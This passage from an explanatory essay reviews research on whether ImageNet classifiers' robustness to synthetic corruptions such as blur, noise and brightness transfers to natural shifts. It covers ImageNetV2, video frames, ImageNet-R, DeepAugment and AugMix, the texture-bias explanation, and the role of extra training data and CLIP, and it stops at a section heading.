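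The results are similar for ResNeXt-101, a larger network. The two techniques together raise its accuracy on corruptions from 49.68% to 65.56%, and its $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 from −0.34 to +0.25. The two networks' gains in $\rho$, each a little over half a point, might be a small real effect, but they are clearly much smaller than the 16-point gain on corruptions.

The other rows fit no simple ordering. DeepAugment alone does better on ImageNetV2 than DeepAugment with AugMix, but worse on corruptions. The network trained on motion blur has the highest $\rho$ in the table but lower corruption accuracy than an ordinary ResNet-50. Its standard accuracy is also almost nine points lower, which makes it impractical. Adversarial training raises average accuracy under attack from 21% to about 60% but lowers accuracy on corruptions by nine points.

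The last row shows that robustness transfers poorly even between synthetic corruptions. Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on one corruption at a time, or on a few together, and tested them on the others. There was some transfer, but each network mostly became robust only to the corruptions it was trained on. A network can learn to ignore a particular kind of noise without learning any more about what a chair looks like. If learning to ignore noise helps so little with blur, it probably won't help much when the chair is lying on its side.

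### Brightness and the other individual corruptions

An average over 20 corruptions might hide one or two that do predict robustness to real changes. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Taori and colleagues asked for results for each corruption, and the appendix reports them. Each cell in the selection below holds two correlations. The first is for images corrupted in memory and passed straight to the model. The second is for the stored images of the public ImageNet-C dataset, which were JPEG-compressed after corruption.

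| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.34 / 0.56 | 0.11 / 0.48 | 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.29 / 0.22 |
| Saturation | 0.35 / 0.55 | 0.08 / 0.43 | 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.38 / 0.26 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.27 / 0.41 | −0.07 / 0.40 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.47 / 0.26 |
| Contrast | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.28 | 0.14 / 0.17 | −0.61 / −0.61 |
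| Fog | 0.14 / 0.28 | 0.07 / 0.31 | −0.04 / 0.04 | −0.59 / −0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | −0.01 / 0.08 | −0.13 / 0.00 | 0.41 / 0.40 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| JPEG compression | 0.04 / 0.09 | −0.11 / 0.01 | 0.43 / 0.44 | 0.80 / 0.80 |

Brightness is the corruption closest to a change in lighting, but its correlation with ObjectNet depends on how the corrupted images are produced. When they are read from stored files, the correlation is 0.48, the highest of any synthetic test in the study, and the correlation with ImageNetV2 is higher still. When the program applies the same edit in memory, the correlation with ObjectNet drops to 0.11. Saturation and Gaussian blur show the same pattern.

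Taori and colleagues kept the two versions apart because earlier work had found that JPEG compression affects accuracy. But compression can't be the whole explanation, since robustness to JPEG compression alone has almost no correlation with ObjectNet. The in-memory edits also come from new code, which may differ from the original in other ways. Whatever the cause, the relation mostly disappears when the file handling changes, so it probably isn't between brightness and pose. The 0.48 figure is also the highest of 43 individual tests, and picking the highest result tends to overstate the relation.

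Training models on a corruption is a more direct test of whether resistance to it helps them on new photographs. The ResNet-50 trained on brightness edits has a $\rho$ of −0.28 on ImageNetV2, close to the −0.36 of an ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues report that training on the other corruptions that correlate best with the photograph collections also brings no substantial effective robustness on those collections.

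The large negative correlations for contrast and fog probably come from a single group of models. Adversarially trained networks do poorly on contrast and similar corruptions, which alter broad areas of the picture instead of fine detail, but they have high $\rho$ on the worst-frame video test. This combination is enough to make the trend across all models negative. The correlations therefore do not show that robustness to fog makes a model worse at video.

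### Video frames, where some robustness does carry over

The correlations of 0.61 and 0.52 on anchor frames are the best evidence in the testbed against its main finding that synthetic robustness does not carry over to real shifts. The same reviewer called some of the correlations fairly strong and asked for an explanation. Taori and colleagues accept that the correlations are significant but leave the reason for them as an open question.

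On YTBB-Robust, at least, training on corruptions really does help. These are results for ResNet-50s on the anchor frames, with relative robustness $\tau$ (the change in raw accuracy that the training brings) beside $\rho$:

| Trained on | $\rho$ | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | +5.4 | +6.3 |
| Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression | +4.8 | +5.0 |
| Gaussian noise | +3.6 | +4.0 |
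| Pixelation | +5.4 | +2.0 |
| Greyscale | +6.9 | +1.8 |

All five networks have positive $\rho$ and $\tau$ on this set, as a useful intervention should. The $\rho$ values may be less reliable because the baseline fits this set worst, but $\tau$ doesn't depend on the baseline. This may be because frames from online video have compression artefacts and blur that resemble the synthetic edits used in training. The gains do not recur consistently on the other natural sets.

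The worst-frame test measures something else, namely how easily small natural changes upset a correct answer. Shankar and colleagues had already compared several kinds of training in this way:

| Model | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor / worst frame | YTBB-Robust, anchor / worst frame |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 67.5% / 52.5% | 57.0% / 43.8% |
| ResNet-50 trained on a corruption | 68.8% / 53.2% | 62.3% / 45.7% |
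| Adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 | 54.3% / 40.8% | 53.6% / 43.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained further on similar video | 80.8% / 65.7% | 91.4% / 82.0% |

They suspected that compression artefacts in a few bad frames might cause the losses, so they tested models trained on noise, blur, contrast changes or JPEG compression. On YTBB-Robust, this training raised accuracy on the anchor frames by about five points, in line with the later results. But the loss between anchor and worst frame grew from 13.2 to 16.6 points, which erased most of the gain on the worst frame. A ResNet-50 trained on video frames from ImageNet-Vid was 13 points more accurate but still lost about 15 points on the worst frame.

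Adversarial training is the only synthetic method with a clear effect on this test. In the testbed, adversarially trained models have an average $\rho$ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. The correlations between robustness to attacks and robustness across frames are 0.84 and 0.70, the highest pair in the study. This makes some sense, since both tests measure whether a model's prediction stays the same under small changes to the image.

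Among the ResNet-50 variants, the average $\tau$ is −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. In the table above, the adversarially trained network loses less accuracy between the anchor and worst frames than the ordinary one. However, on ImageNet-Vid-Robust its accuracy is 13 points lower on the anchor frames and also lower on the worst frames, so a user who wants correct labels on video would still choose the ordinary network.

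### The opposite finding on video

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, had instead concluded that simple colour edits are a good stand-in for real video. They trained each of 12 architectures twice on labelled YouTube frames, once from scratch and once starting from an ImageNet model. For these 24 models, they measured how often a correct answer on one frame stayed correct on neighbouring frames and after each of ten kinds of edit. The correlation with video robustness was 0.97 for small sideways shifts of the picture, 0.96 for saturation, 0.95 for hue and 0.93 for brightness. It was much lower for Gaussian noise (0.65) and JPEG compression (0.40), and slightly negative for pixelation.

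Taori and colleagues report figures of about 0.15 to 0.4 for brightness and saturation on the worst-frame tests. They think the main reason for the disagreement is standard accuracy. A more accurate model is more often right about both the next frame and a recoloured one, so the two scores rise together even if the two kinds of robustness are unrelated. Counting only cases where the first answer was correct removes some, but not all, of this effect.

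The design of the earlier study strengthens the objection. The models trained from scratch reached 72.5% to 80.4% accuracy and those that started from ImageNet reached 83.9% to 88.7%, so the 24 points form two separate clusters. Anything that improves with accuracy would give a high correlation across that gap. Robustness to noise and pixelation evidently did not improve with accuracy in the same way, so the colour result is still somewhat informative. The data also differ, because people checked each frame in the two later test sets and removed those where the object had moved or blurred too much.

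Training on saturation edits made one network in the testbed much more robust to saturation changes but barely more robust to video. It loses only 1 point of accuracy when the saturation changes, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. On the worst video frames, it loses 18 points and the ordinary network loses 19.

The colour edits may be usable for ranking ordinary models by how steady they are on video, although standard accuracy would produce much the same ranking without the extra testing. They don't offer a way to make a model steadier. Gu and colleagues tried adversarial training and several regularisation methods, with 25 settings for each, and found none that helped on all 12 architectures. The largest improvements they describe are a little over one point.

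The largest change to any single colour value between neighbouring video frames, a fifteenth of a second apart, averaged 213 on a scale of 0 to 255. Adversarial tests usually allow a change of at most 16, and the testbed's larger $\ell_\infty$ limit was 2. At least 99.9% of the frame pairs that caused a model to make an error lay outside the range that adversarial tests cover. Any gain that adversarially trained networks show on video therefore doesn't come from the frames resembling the attacks used in training.

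### How far the conclusion reaches

Taori and colleagues qualify their conclusion. They tested aggregate measures, and they say that a specific synthetic shift might still predict a specific natural one. Their conclusion covers "current" interventions and the natural shifts "presently available", which means the methods of 2020 and seven tests. They also don't want the paper used as an argument against research on corruptions or attacks, which they consider worth studying in their own right.

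The NeurIPS reviewers criticized the choice of natural shifts most sharply. One thought ImageNetV2 was a poor lead example because much of the accuracy loss on it might come from subtle statistical effects in how its images were selected. This reviewer softened the objection after learning of an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on the ImageNet and ImageNetV2 photographs, but the reviewer still preferred ObjectNet. Leading with ObjectNet would have made the case stronger, since the correlations on it are lower.

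The reviewer's other, stronger complaint is that the original seven shifts all consist of fairly ImageNet-like pictures, and none isolates an identifiable condition such as night or bad weather. Another reviewer similarly argued that ImageNet is too carefully curated to contain much natural variation. If simulated fog and darkening help anywhere, they should help with real fog and darkness, but the testbed has no separate test of either. Its results are strong evidence against corruption scores as a general measure of robustness, but much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a synthetic test can predict the particular real change it imitates.

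Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R after the reviews, where some interventions did have a clear effect. They also cite a concurrent study in which Djolonga and colleagues tested 40 models on the same natural shifts and reached similar conclusions.

### Two checks from 2026

Synthetic robustness might carry over better with training methods developed since 2020. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a CLIP model to the test images as they arrive, without using their labels, and concludes that the method's robustness extends beyond synthetic corruptions. It reports the best accuracy among comparable methods on ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, by 0.7 to 1.7 points over the nearest rival. However, the paper compares raw accuracy, so part of the lead could come from higher accuracy in general. The method also adapts to each new set of images,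 which the fixed models in the 2020 testbed could not do. Even if the paper's conclusion is right, one method can do well on both kinds of test while the correlation across methods remains weak.

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, August 2026) suggests that synthetic robustness does not carry over. The study trained small vision transformers on 100 of the ImageNet classes. A transformer's attention maps determine which parts of the picture exchange information. Some networks started from the weights of a network that had already learned from unlabelled images, some learned only to copy that network's attention maps, and some trained from scratch. The main question was how much robustness comes with the copied maps, but the study also tested the same networks on both synthetic perturbations and real changes.

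Ponnock defines effective robustness as accuracy on the shifted images divided by standard accuracy, which differs from the $\rho$ used here. Averaged over four natural test sets, this ratio was about 0.49 for the networks that inherited weights, 0.49 for those that copied attention maps and completed their full training schedules, and about 0.42 for those trained from scratch. The order was different on ImageNet-C. The network with inherited weights was still first at 0.755, but the one trained from scratch came second at 0.722, ahead of all three attention-copying networks, which scored between 0.707 and 0.712. Corruption scores would therefore favor training from scratch over copying attention maps, even though it does much worse on real photographs and drawings.

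This single reversal is fragile. The ImageNet-C comparison uses only one network with inherited weights and one trained from scratch, and the corruption score of one attention-copying network rose by 6.1 points just from finishing its training, several times the gap that reverses the order. Ponnock suggests that the corruptions may interact differently with the image edits used during each kind of training, and bases no main claim on ImageNet-C alone. The natural side of the comparison is also somewhat narrow, since two of its sets cover only 15 and 19 of the 100 classes.

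## The case that synthetic robustness carries over to some real changes

Robustness on edited images has mostly been found not to carry over to real changes, but there are exceptions. The best documented ones come from the 2020 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues that introduced ImageNet-R. That paper is partly a reply to "When Robustness Doesn't Promote Robustness", an early draft that Taori and colleagues posted in late 2019 with results on only ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The finished study by Taori and colleagues therefore faced objections from a paper that came out three weeks after the study's submission deadline and built on what looked like an earlier version of the same study. One NeurIPS reviewer called this absurd.

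Hendrycks and colleagues tested the draft's claim that training on edited images does not help on natural shifts, along with six other ideas about robustness, such as that larger networks or more training data improve it. They doubted that the existing test sets could settle the matter, because those sets differ from ImageNet in many ways at once. They also cite Engstrom and colleagues, whose analysis was the basis for the same NeurIPS reviewer's doubts about ImageNetV2. That analysis put the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 at only 3.6% after correcting for selection bias. If the real loss is that small, a training method can recover little accuracy there, so its failure to help is weak evidence against it.

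One good counterexample would refute the claim that training on synthetic perturbations never helps, but not the more careful 2020 conclusion that averages over many synthetic tests predict natural robustness weakly at best. Some of the dispute comes from the difference between these two claims.

### How AugMix edits a photograph

The counterexamples rely mainly on two methods of editing training images, AugMix and DeepAugment. Both use varied edits, because a network trained on one corruption mostly becomes robust only to that one. But a long series of edits soon makes the picture unrecognisable. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, get around this by running several short series side by side and averaging the results:

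1. Draw three chains at random, each made of one to three simple edits, such as rotating the picture, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of colour levels.
2. Apply each chain to its own copy of the photograph.
3. Average the three copies pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to 1.
4. Blend that average with the untouched photograph, again in a random proportion.

In symbols, with $x$ for the photograph, $c_i$ for the chains, $w_i$ for their weights and $m$ for the share of the original,

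$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,c_i(x)$$

At the default settings, every value of $m$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the original makes up half of the result on average.

The second part of the method is a penalty for inconsistent answers. For each photograph the program makes two AugMix versions and asks the network for its class probabilities on all three pictures. Call these $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their average $M$. Training then minimises the usual classification loss on the original plus a multiple of the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

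$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\|M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\big)$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose there are only two classes and the network gives "toucan" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.7 and 0.5 on the two versions. The average is 0.7 and the divergence comes to about 0.07. It would be zero if all three answers were the same, so the network can lower its loss by giving steadier answers.

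None of the edits that AugMix applies to training images is among the ImageNet-C corruptions. The researchers removed contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness from their initial list, and they used no noise or blur. Any gain on ImageNet-C therefore comes on corruptions that the network has not trained on. AugMix cut the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 28.4% to 12.4%, and the mean Corruption Error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 65.3.

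### How DeepAugment edits a photograph

DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced together with ImageNet-R, alters a photograph by damaging a second neural network, one that takes in an image and outputs an image, and then passing the photograph through it. They used two such networks, one that compresses and reconstructs images and one that sharpens low-resolution ones.

The program loads the network's trained weights and applies a random selection of distortions to them, such as setting some to zero, reversing their sign or flipping them around. It also distorts the intermediate signals between layers as the photograph passes through. The resulting image still shows the same object in the same place, but with odd colours, smears and surface patterns that vary with the distortions. In the published outline of the code, the program has a 5% chance of choosing new distortions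 at each photograph, so about twenty photographs in a row share a set. These images form a fixed set of extra training data and keep their original labels.

The two methods work well together. A ResNet-50 trained with both has a mean Corruption Error of 53.6, compared with 60.4 for DeepAugment alone, and its error on clean photographs rises only from 23.9% to 24.2%.

### Paintings, toys and other renditions

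ImageNet-R is a natural shift because nobody edited its pictures of paintings, embroidery and plush toys to test a classifier. The table shows error rates on ImageNet-R, on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, and on two sets of blurred images. All the networks except the last are ResNet-50s.

| Training or model | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | Simulated blur | Real blur |
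|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.9% | 63.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 62% | 56.9% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 61% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial training ($\ell_\infty$) | 25.1% | 68.6% | 74% | 71.6% |
| Pretraining on the full ImageNet | 7.0% | 62.8% | 59% | 54.8% |
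| Added attention layers | 7.0% | 63.2% | 62% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8% | 58.7% | 58% | 54.3% |

DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error on renditions by 10.7 points, from 63.9% to 53.2%. The error on ordinary photographs stays near 8%, so better standard accuracy can't explain the gain. Both $\rho$ and $\tau$ are positive, as they should be for a useful intervention. The same training has a similar effect on a larger network, ResNeXt-101, lowering its error on renditions from 57.5% to 47.9% while its error on ordinary photographs hardly changes (6.2% before, 6.1% after).

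Not every edit has this effect. Training on speckle noise gains only 1.8 points. Style transfer, which repaints the training photographs in the style of artworks, gains 5.4 points, as one might expect on a test set with many paintings. DeepAugment does slightly better without imitating the style of any artwork.

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly compare the gap between the two error rates, which is a poor measure for the reasons given earlier. Adversarial training has the smallest gap of the ten networks, 43.5 points against 56.0 for ordinary training, but also the highest error on ImageNet-R. DeepAugment also does better on the error rate itself, so the case for it doesn't depend on the gap.

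Hendrycks and colleagues write in their abstract that their augmentation outperforms models pretrained on 1,000 times more labelled data, which is true on ImageNet-C but not on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-C, the augmented ResNeXt-101 has a mean Corruption Error of 44.5, against 51.7 for the one pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures. On ImageNet-R, the Instagram model's error rate is 24.2%, half that of the augmented model. Instagram is full of artistic renditions, so the paintings and toys in ImageNet-R may not be much of a shift for that model.

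### Real blur

The second counterexample involves real blur, which is closer than a plush toucan to the kind of change that affects street cameras. Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs of objects from those classes. They compared error on these photographs with error on the four simulated blurs of ImageNet-C.

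Every method in the table that lowered the error on ImageNet-C also lowered it on the real blurry photographs, and adversarial training raised both errors. Across the ten networks, the correlation between the simulated and real blur columns is about 0.87. This correlation doesn't depend on the adversarially trained network, an outlier in both columns, and rises to about 0.94 without it.

But these are raw error rates, so part of the agreement must come from standard accuracy. The ResNet-152 has no special training and beats the ResNet-50 by 4.4 points on real blur, about as much as AugMix gains. AugMix also improves accuracy on clean photographs by 1.4 points, so it is unclear how much of its gain on real blur is robustness. The combined method is better evidence because it gains 7.0 points on real blur and is very slightly worse on clean photographs.

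The same method gains 20 points on simulated blur, so only about a third of the improvement shows up in real photographs. The test set also has only 1,000 images, and with errors near 55%, the 95% margin for a single network is about three points either way. Comparisons on the same photographs are somewhat more precise, but the gains of around two points for speckle noise, style transfer and attention layers could still be partly chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the seven-point gain.

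Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". The evidence covers only blur, one of the benchmark's four families of corruption. They list real snow, fog and low-light noise among the changes a model should withstand, but they collected no photographs of these. Blur is unlikely to be the only corruption that resembles its real counterpart, though the amount of robustness that carries over could well differ between corruptions.

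### Clothes seen from another side

The same paper contains two tests in which augmentation helped little or not at all, and one of them varies viewpoint. DeepFashion Remixed is a set of clothing photographs labelled by how each garment appears in the frame. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 48,000 training images that all show garments from the side or back, at medium size, partly hidden and without zoom, then built eight test sets that each change one of these four properties. A photograph can contain several garments, so the score is mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images that contain a type of garment above those that don't. A perfect score is 100.

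Two of the eight test sets concern viewpoint. In one the garment appears from the front, and in the other nobody is wearing it. (The results table in the paper labels the first of these "Side/Back", which is the viewpoint of the training images. The description of the dataset and the list of test-set sizes both give frontal, so the table's label is probably a slip.)

| Training or model | Familiar images | Average of eight shifts | Seen from the front | Not worn |
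|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 55.1 | 63.2 | 50.5 |
| Speckle noise | 78.9 | 55.8 | 63.8 | 55.7 |
| Style transfer | 80.2 | 57.1 | 65.1 | 58.4 |
| DeepAugment | 79.7 | 56.3 | 65.5 | 54.6 |
| AugMix | 80.4 | 57.3 | 66.6 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.0 | 57.1 | 65.6 | 57.7 |
| Pretraining on the full ImageNet | 80.8 | 58.3 | 67.3 | 63.0 |

AugMix gains an average of 2.2 points on the shifted images, but it also gains 2.8 on the familiar ones. The larger network, without any augmentation, gains almost exactly as much on both. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that nothing improved accuracy on the shifted images substantially more than accuracy on the familiar images would explain. DeepAugment, the best single method on ImageNet-R, is one of the weaker methods here.

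The frontal images are the closest thing in the paper to a change of pose, and they follow the same pattern. The gains are larger on garments that nobody is wearing, at almost 7 points for AugMix and almost 8 for style transfer, but the plain ResNet-152 gains 7.2, so these are again about what a somewhat better model would achieve. Only pretraining gains clearly more, at 12.5 points. This split also changes more than the camera position, because a shirt on a hanger has a different shape from a shirt on a person.

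Making the edit imitate the real change did not help much either. Random Erasure deletes rectangles from the training images to imitate partly hidden objects. It raised the score on heavily hidden garments from 41.2 to 42.6, about the same gain as on familiar images. Style transfer did better, with 43.2. The deleted rectangles may be too crude an imitation of real obstructions, such as an arm or a handbag in front of a coat.

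### Shopfronts in France

StreetView StoreFronts is a dataset of shopfronts cropped from Google Street View, which the model sorts into 20 types of business. The 200,000 training images come from the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 and were taken with a newer camera system. Each of four test sets differs from the training data in one way: an older camera, the year 2017, the year 2018, or France as the location.

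The older camera and the earlier years made little difference. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error of 27.2% on familiar images and between 27.7% and 28.6% on those three sets. On the French images, its error was 56.7%. Errors also roughly doubled with the other training methods, to between 55.4% and 59.3%. AugMix did best, 1.3 points better than ordinary training, while DeepAugment made the network worse on both familiar and French images. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that French shops differ in architecture and storefront design, and that existing augmentations may not be varied enough to cover these differences. Google's images are not public, so other researchers can't repeat the test or look for what went wrong.

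Augmentation also helped little on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier ResNet-50s got wrong. The combined method raised accuracy from 2.2% to 3.9%, while the ResNet-152 reached 6.1%.

Given these mixed results, Hendrycks and colleagues think robustness is "multivariate", meaning that no single property of a model determines how well it performs under every shift. They think researchers should report results on several kinds of shift instead of one score.

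### The answer from Taori and colleagues

In response, Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their testbed and confirmed the main result. DeepAugment with AugMix has an effective robustness $\rho$, measured against the baseline trend, of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R for the ResNet-50 and 11.2 for the ResNeXt-101. On the anchor frames of the two video sets, DeepAugment's $\rho$ is comparable to that of networks trained on several corruptions at once. They found that DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

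Across all the non-standard models, $\rho$ on ImageNet-R has a correlation of 0.30 with robustness to attacks and 0.35 with robustness to corruptions. Among models whose intervention is neither adversarial training nor extra data, the correlation with corruption robustness is 0.76, which means the two measures share about 58% of their variation, compared with 12% across all the non-standard models.

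Both corruption figures can be right because they apply to different comparisons. Across all available models, corruption scores are of little use for predicting performance on ImageNet-R. A model trained on a billion Instagram pictures can recognise a painted toucan because its training data contained paintings, however well or badly it handles simulated fog. The scores are much more informative when comparing augmentation methods on a single training set.

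The 0.76 correlation is less reliable than it looks. Taori and colleagues calculated it after noticing the trend in a scatter plot, and the group contains many variants of the same few methods. The DeepAugment networks also score very high on both measures, and a few such points can raise a correlation considerably. Still, the controlled comparison of one ResNet-50 with and without the augmentation doesn't depend on any correlation.

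Adversarial training has mixed results on ImageNet-R. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Hendrycks and colleagues lost 4.7 points there, but an adversarially trained network in the testbed, with added layers for removing noise from its internal signals, has a $\rho$ of 22.7 points and a $\tau$ of +5.7. A network trained with AdvProp, another method based on adversarial images, has the highest ImageNet-R accuracy of any model without extra data, 57.8%. Taori and colleagues leave open why resistance to tiny perturbations should help with paintings and sculptures.

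In the abstract of the first version of their paper, dated 1 July 2020, Taori and colleagues wrote of "little to no transfer" from current synthetic shifts to natural ones. In the second version, dated 14 September, they changed this to "often little to no transfer". The published paper thus allows for the exceptions that Hendrycks and colleagues found, though the two groups still differ on how much weight to give them.

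### Texture as the explanation

Much of the dispute disappears if synthetic edits improve robustness only to real changes that affect the same aspect of the image. Texture is the best candidate for that aspect. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet identify objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely mainly on shape. Such a network may recognise a zebra by its stripes but fail on a line drawing of one. Gavrikov (2024) recounts in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization* that Geirhos and colleagues also found that training on images without informative texture improved robustness on some benchmarks, including common corruptions.

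Noise, blur and compression change the grain, sharpness and pattern of small patches of an image, which researchers call local image statistics, but leave the large outlines alone. Style transfer and DeepAugment change these statistics too. A network trained on the same toucan with many different surfaces can no longer depend on the surface, so it should do better on a carved or embroidered toucan, or on one whose feathers have blurred away. This would explain why synthetic robustness carries over to ImageNet-R and real blur but not to French architecture or a coat seen from the front.

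Noise2Net, a variant of DeepAugment, adds some support. It replaces the damaged image network with a small, untrained one with random weights. A ResNet-50 trained on its output misclassifies 57.6% of ImageNet-R images, compared with 57.8% for DeepAugment. The edits evidently don't need to come from a trained network, and scrambling the fine detail in enough different ways seems to be sufficient.

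Reduced texture bias may not fully explain these accuracy gains. Hendrycks and colleagues infer from the gains that augmentation and larger networks reduce texture bias, but the reduced bias is supposed to explain those same gains. Gavrikov compared several proposed biases of ImageNet models and found that none explains generalization by itself and that many earlier correlations have outliers. Texture is also useful information. In the testbed of Taori and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained on the stylised photographs has a standard accuracy of 60.2%, 16 points below an ordinary one. Its $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 is +1.4, but hardly anyone would accept that loss of standard accuracy.

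The texture explanation fits the results better than the simplest alternative, which is that DeepAugment works better with ImageNet training data. Both successes involve models trained on ImageNet, while the fashion and shopfront models were trained on separate datasets. But DeepAugment also brings no effective robustness on ObjectNet, where the models are trained on ImageNet. The texture explanation still rests on few test sets, and Hendrycks and colleagues drew the boundary after seeing the results.

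### What follows for pose and lighting

The texture explanation implies that synthetic robustness should not help with changes in pose. Turning a chair on its side changes its outline but barely alters the wood grain or the weave of the seat. A network that has learned to ignore surface detail could even do worse than before if it now relies more on the outline. In the test with frontal clothing images, the augmented networks showed no benefit, which is consistent with the texture explanation, but none did worse.

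Some lighting changes, such as a dim room or an overcast sky, alter brightness, contrast and graininess across the whole image, roughly as several synthetic corruptions do. Some robustness is likely to carry over to these changes, most likely for low-light noise, because the augmentations help so much with simulated noise. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the Corruption Error from 80 to 46 on Gaussian noise and from 71 to 48 on contrast. On brightness it lowers the Corruption Error only from 57 to 52, which reduces the average error from 32% to about 29%, so even full carry-over would reduce error by only about three percentage points.

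Light from a new direction moves the highlights, adds shadows with hard edges and leaves parts of the object in the dark. None of the edits in AugMix or DeepAugment is designed to imitate these effects. If the texture explanation is right, training on those edits should help a network recognize a chair in a grainy photograph taken at dusk, but not a chair lit from one side by a desk lamp. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test either prediction.

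## The case that training data matters more than robustness techniques

The largest gains on real photographs have come from models trained on images other than the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. The dispute over synthetic tests is mostly about training methods applied to that same ImageNet set. If the choice of training images matters most, someone who wants a classifier to recognise a chair on its side should collect more varied photographs, and it matters less whether robustness to synthetic fog and blur carries over to unusual poses.

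### Extra data in the 2020 testbed

Taori and colleagues looked at models more accurate than a ResNet-50 and found clear effective robustness ($\rho$) on ImageNetV2 mainly in those trained on a lot of extra data. The last model in the table also had extra data but gained nothing from it.

| Model | Training data beyond the usual set | $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 classes of the full ImageNet | +2.1 |
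| Several ResNeXt networks | 1 billion Instagram pictures | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | JFT-300M, 300 million images | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M, 300 million images | −0.23 |

These numbers are small. GoogLeNet, an old network trained without extra data, is 1.0 point above the same line. NoisyStudent's 1.1 points mean only that it loses 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the 8.6 the trend predicts. In 2020, the case for data rested more on its gains across several natural test sets. On the worst-frame video tests, NoisyStudent has a $\rho$ of 7.4 points on YTBB-Robust and 2.4 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The best extra-data model reaches 29.1 on ImageNet-R.

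Two models in the table used JFT-300M, a private Google collection, and only one of them, NoisyStudent, is above the line. The two are different networks, and NoisyStudent also uses self-training, in which one model labels new images and the next model learns from those labels. Its 1.1 points may therefore come as much from technique as from data. Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels could explain why some large collections help and others don't.

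Models trained on less of ImageNet were less accurate, but they stayed on the line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy. This held for models trained on a half, a quarter and so on down to one thirty-second of the images, and for models trained on only 500, 250 or 125 classes. More photographs of the same kind evidently make a model more accurate without making it more robust.

Taori and colleagues were cautious in their conclusions from this. A random subset of ImageNet has the same mix of pictures as the whole, so removing images is a poor proxy for adding Instagram images. Extra data might also begin to help only when a model is nearly perfect on the original kind of photograph, and no subset of ImageNet is large enough to test that. They attribute the benefit to diversity, but the testbed doesn't measure it, so diversity is their best guess at what some of the larger collections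 have and ImageNet lacks.

### What CLIP changed

The evidence became much stronger in 2021, when Radford and colleagues at OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying text. CLIP has two networks, one for pictures and one for text, that learn to give similar outputs for a matching pair and different outputs for a mismatched one. To classify a photograph, CLIP picks the closest match among phrases such as "a photo of a toucan". Users only have to supply the names of the categories, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's post announcing the model. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because the model needs no labelled examples from ImageNet.

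OpenAI compared a large CLIP model with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 of the same standard accuracy.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |

On ImageNetV2, the ResNet-101 loses 11.9 points and CLIP loses 6.1. The difference of 5.8 points is more than twice the best $\rho$ of any accurate model in the 2020 testbed. On ImageNet-R, CLIP is right more than twice as often as the ResNet-101. CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet partly because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes. OpenAI wrote that CLIP closes the "robustness gap" by up to 75%.

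The networks also differ in architecture, but Radford and colleagues found that neither architecture nor size affected the robustness of their CLIP models, according to Fang, Ilharco and colleagues. A more serious doubt is that CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, which lowers its standard accuracy and so inflates its $\rho$, as Shi and colleagues showed for similar models. This could explain a good part of the 5.8 points on ImageNetV2 but seems unlikely to explain 51 points on ImageNet-R.

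### What training on ImageNet costs

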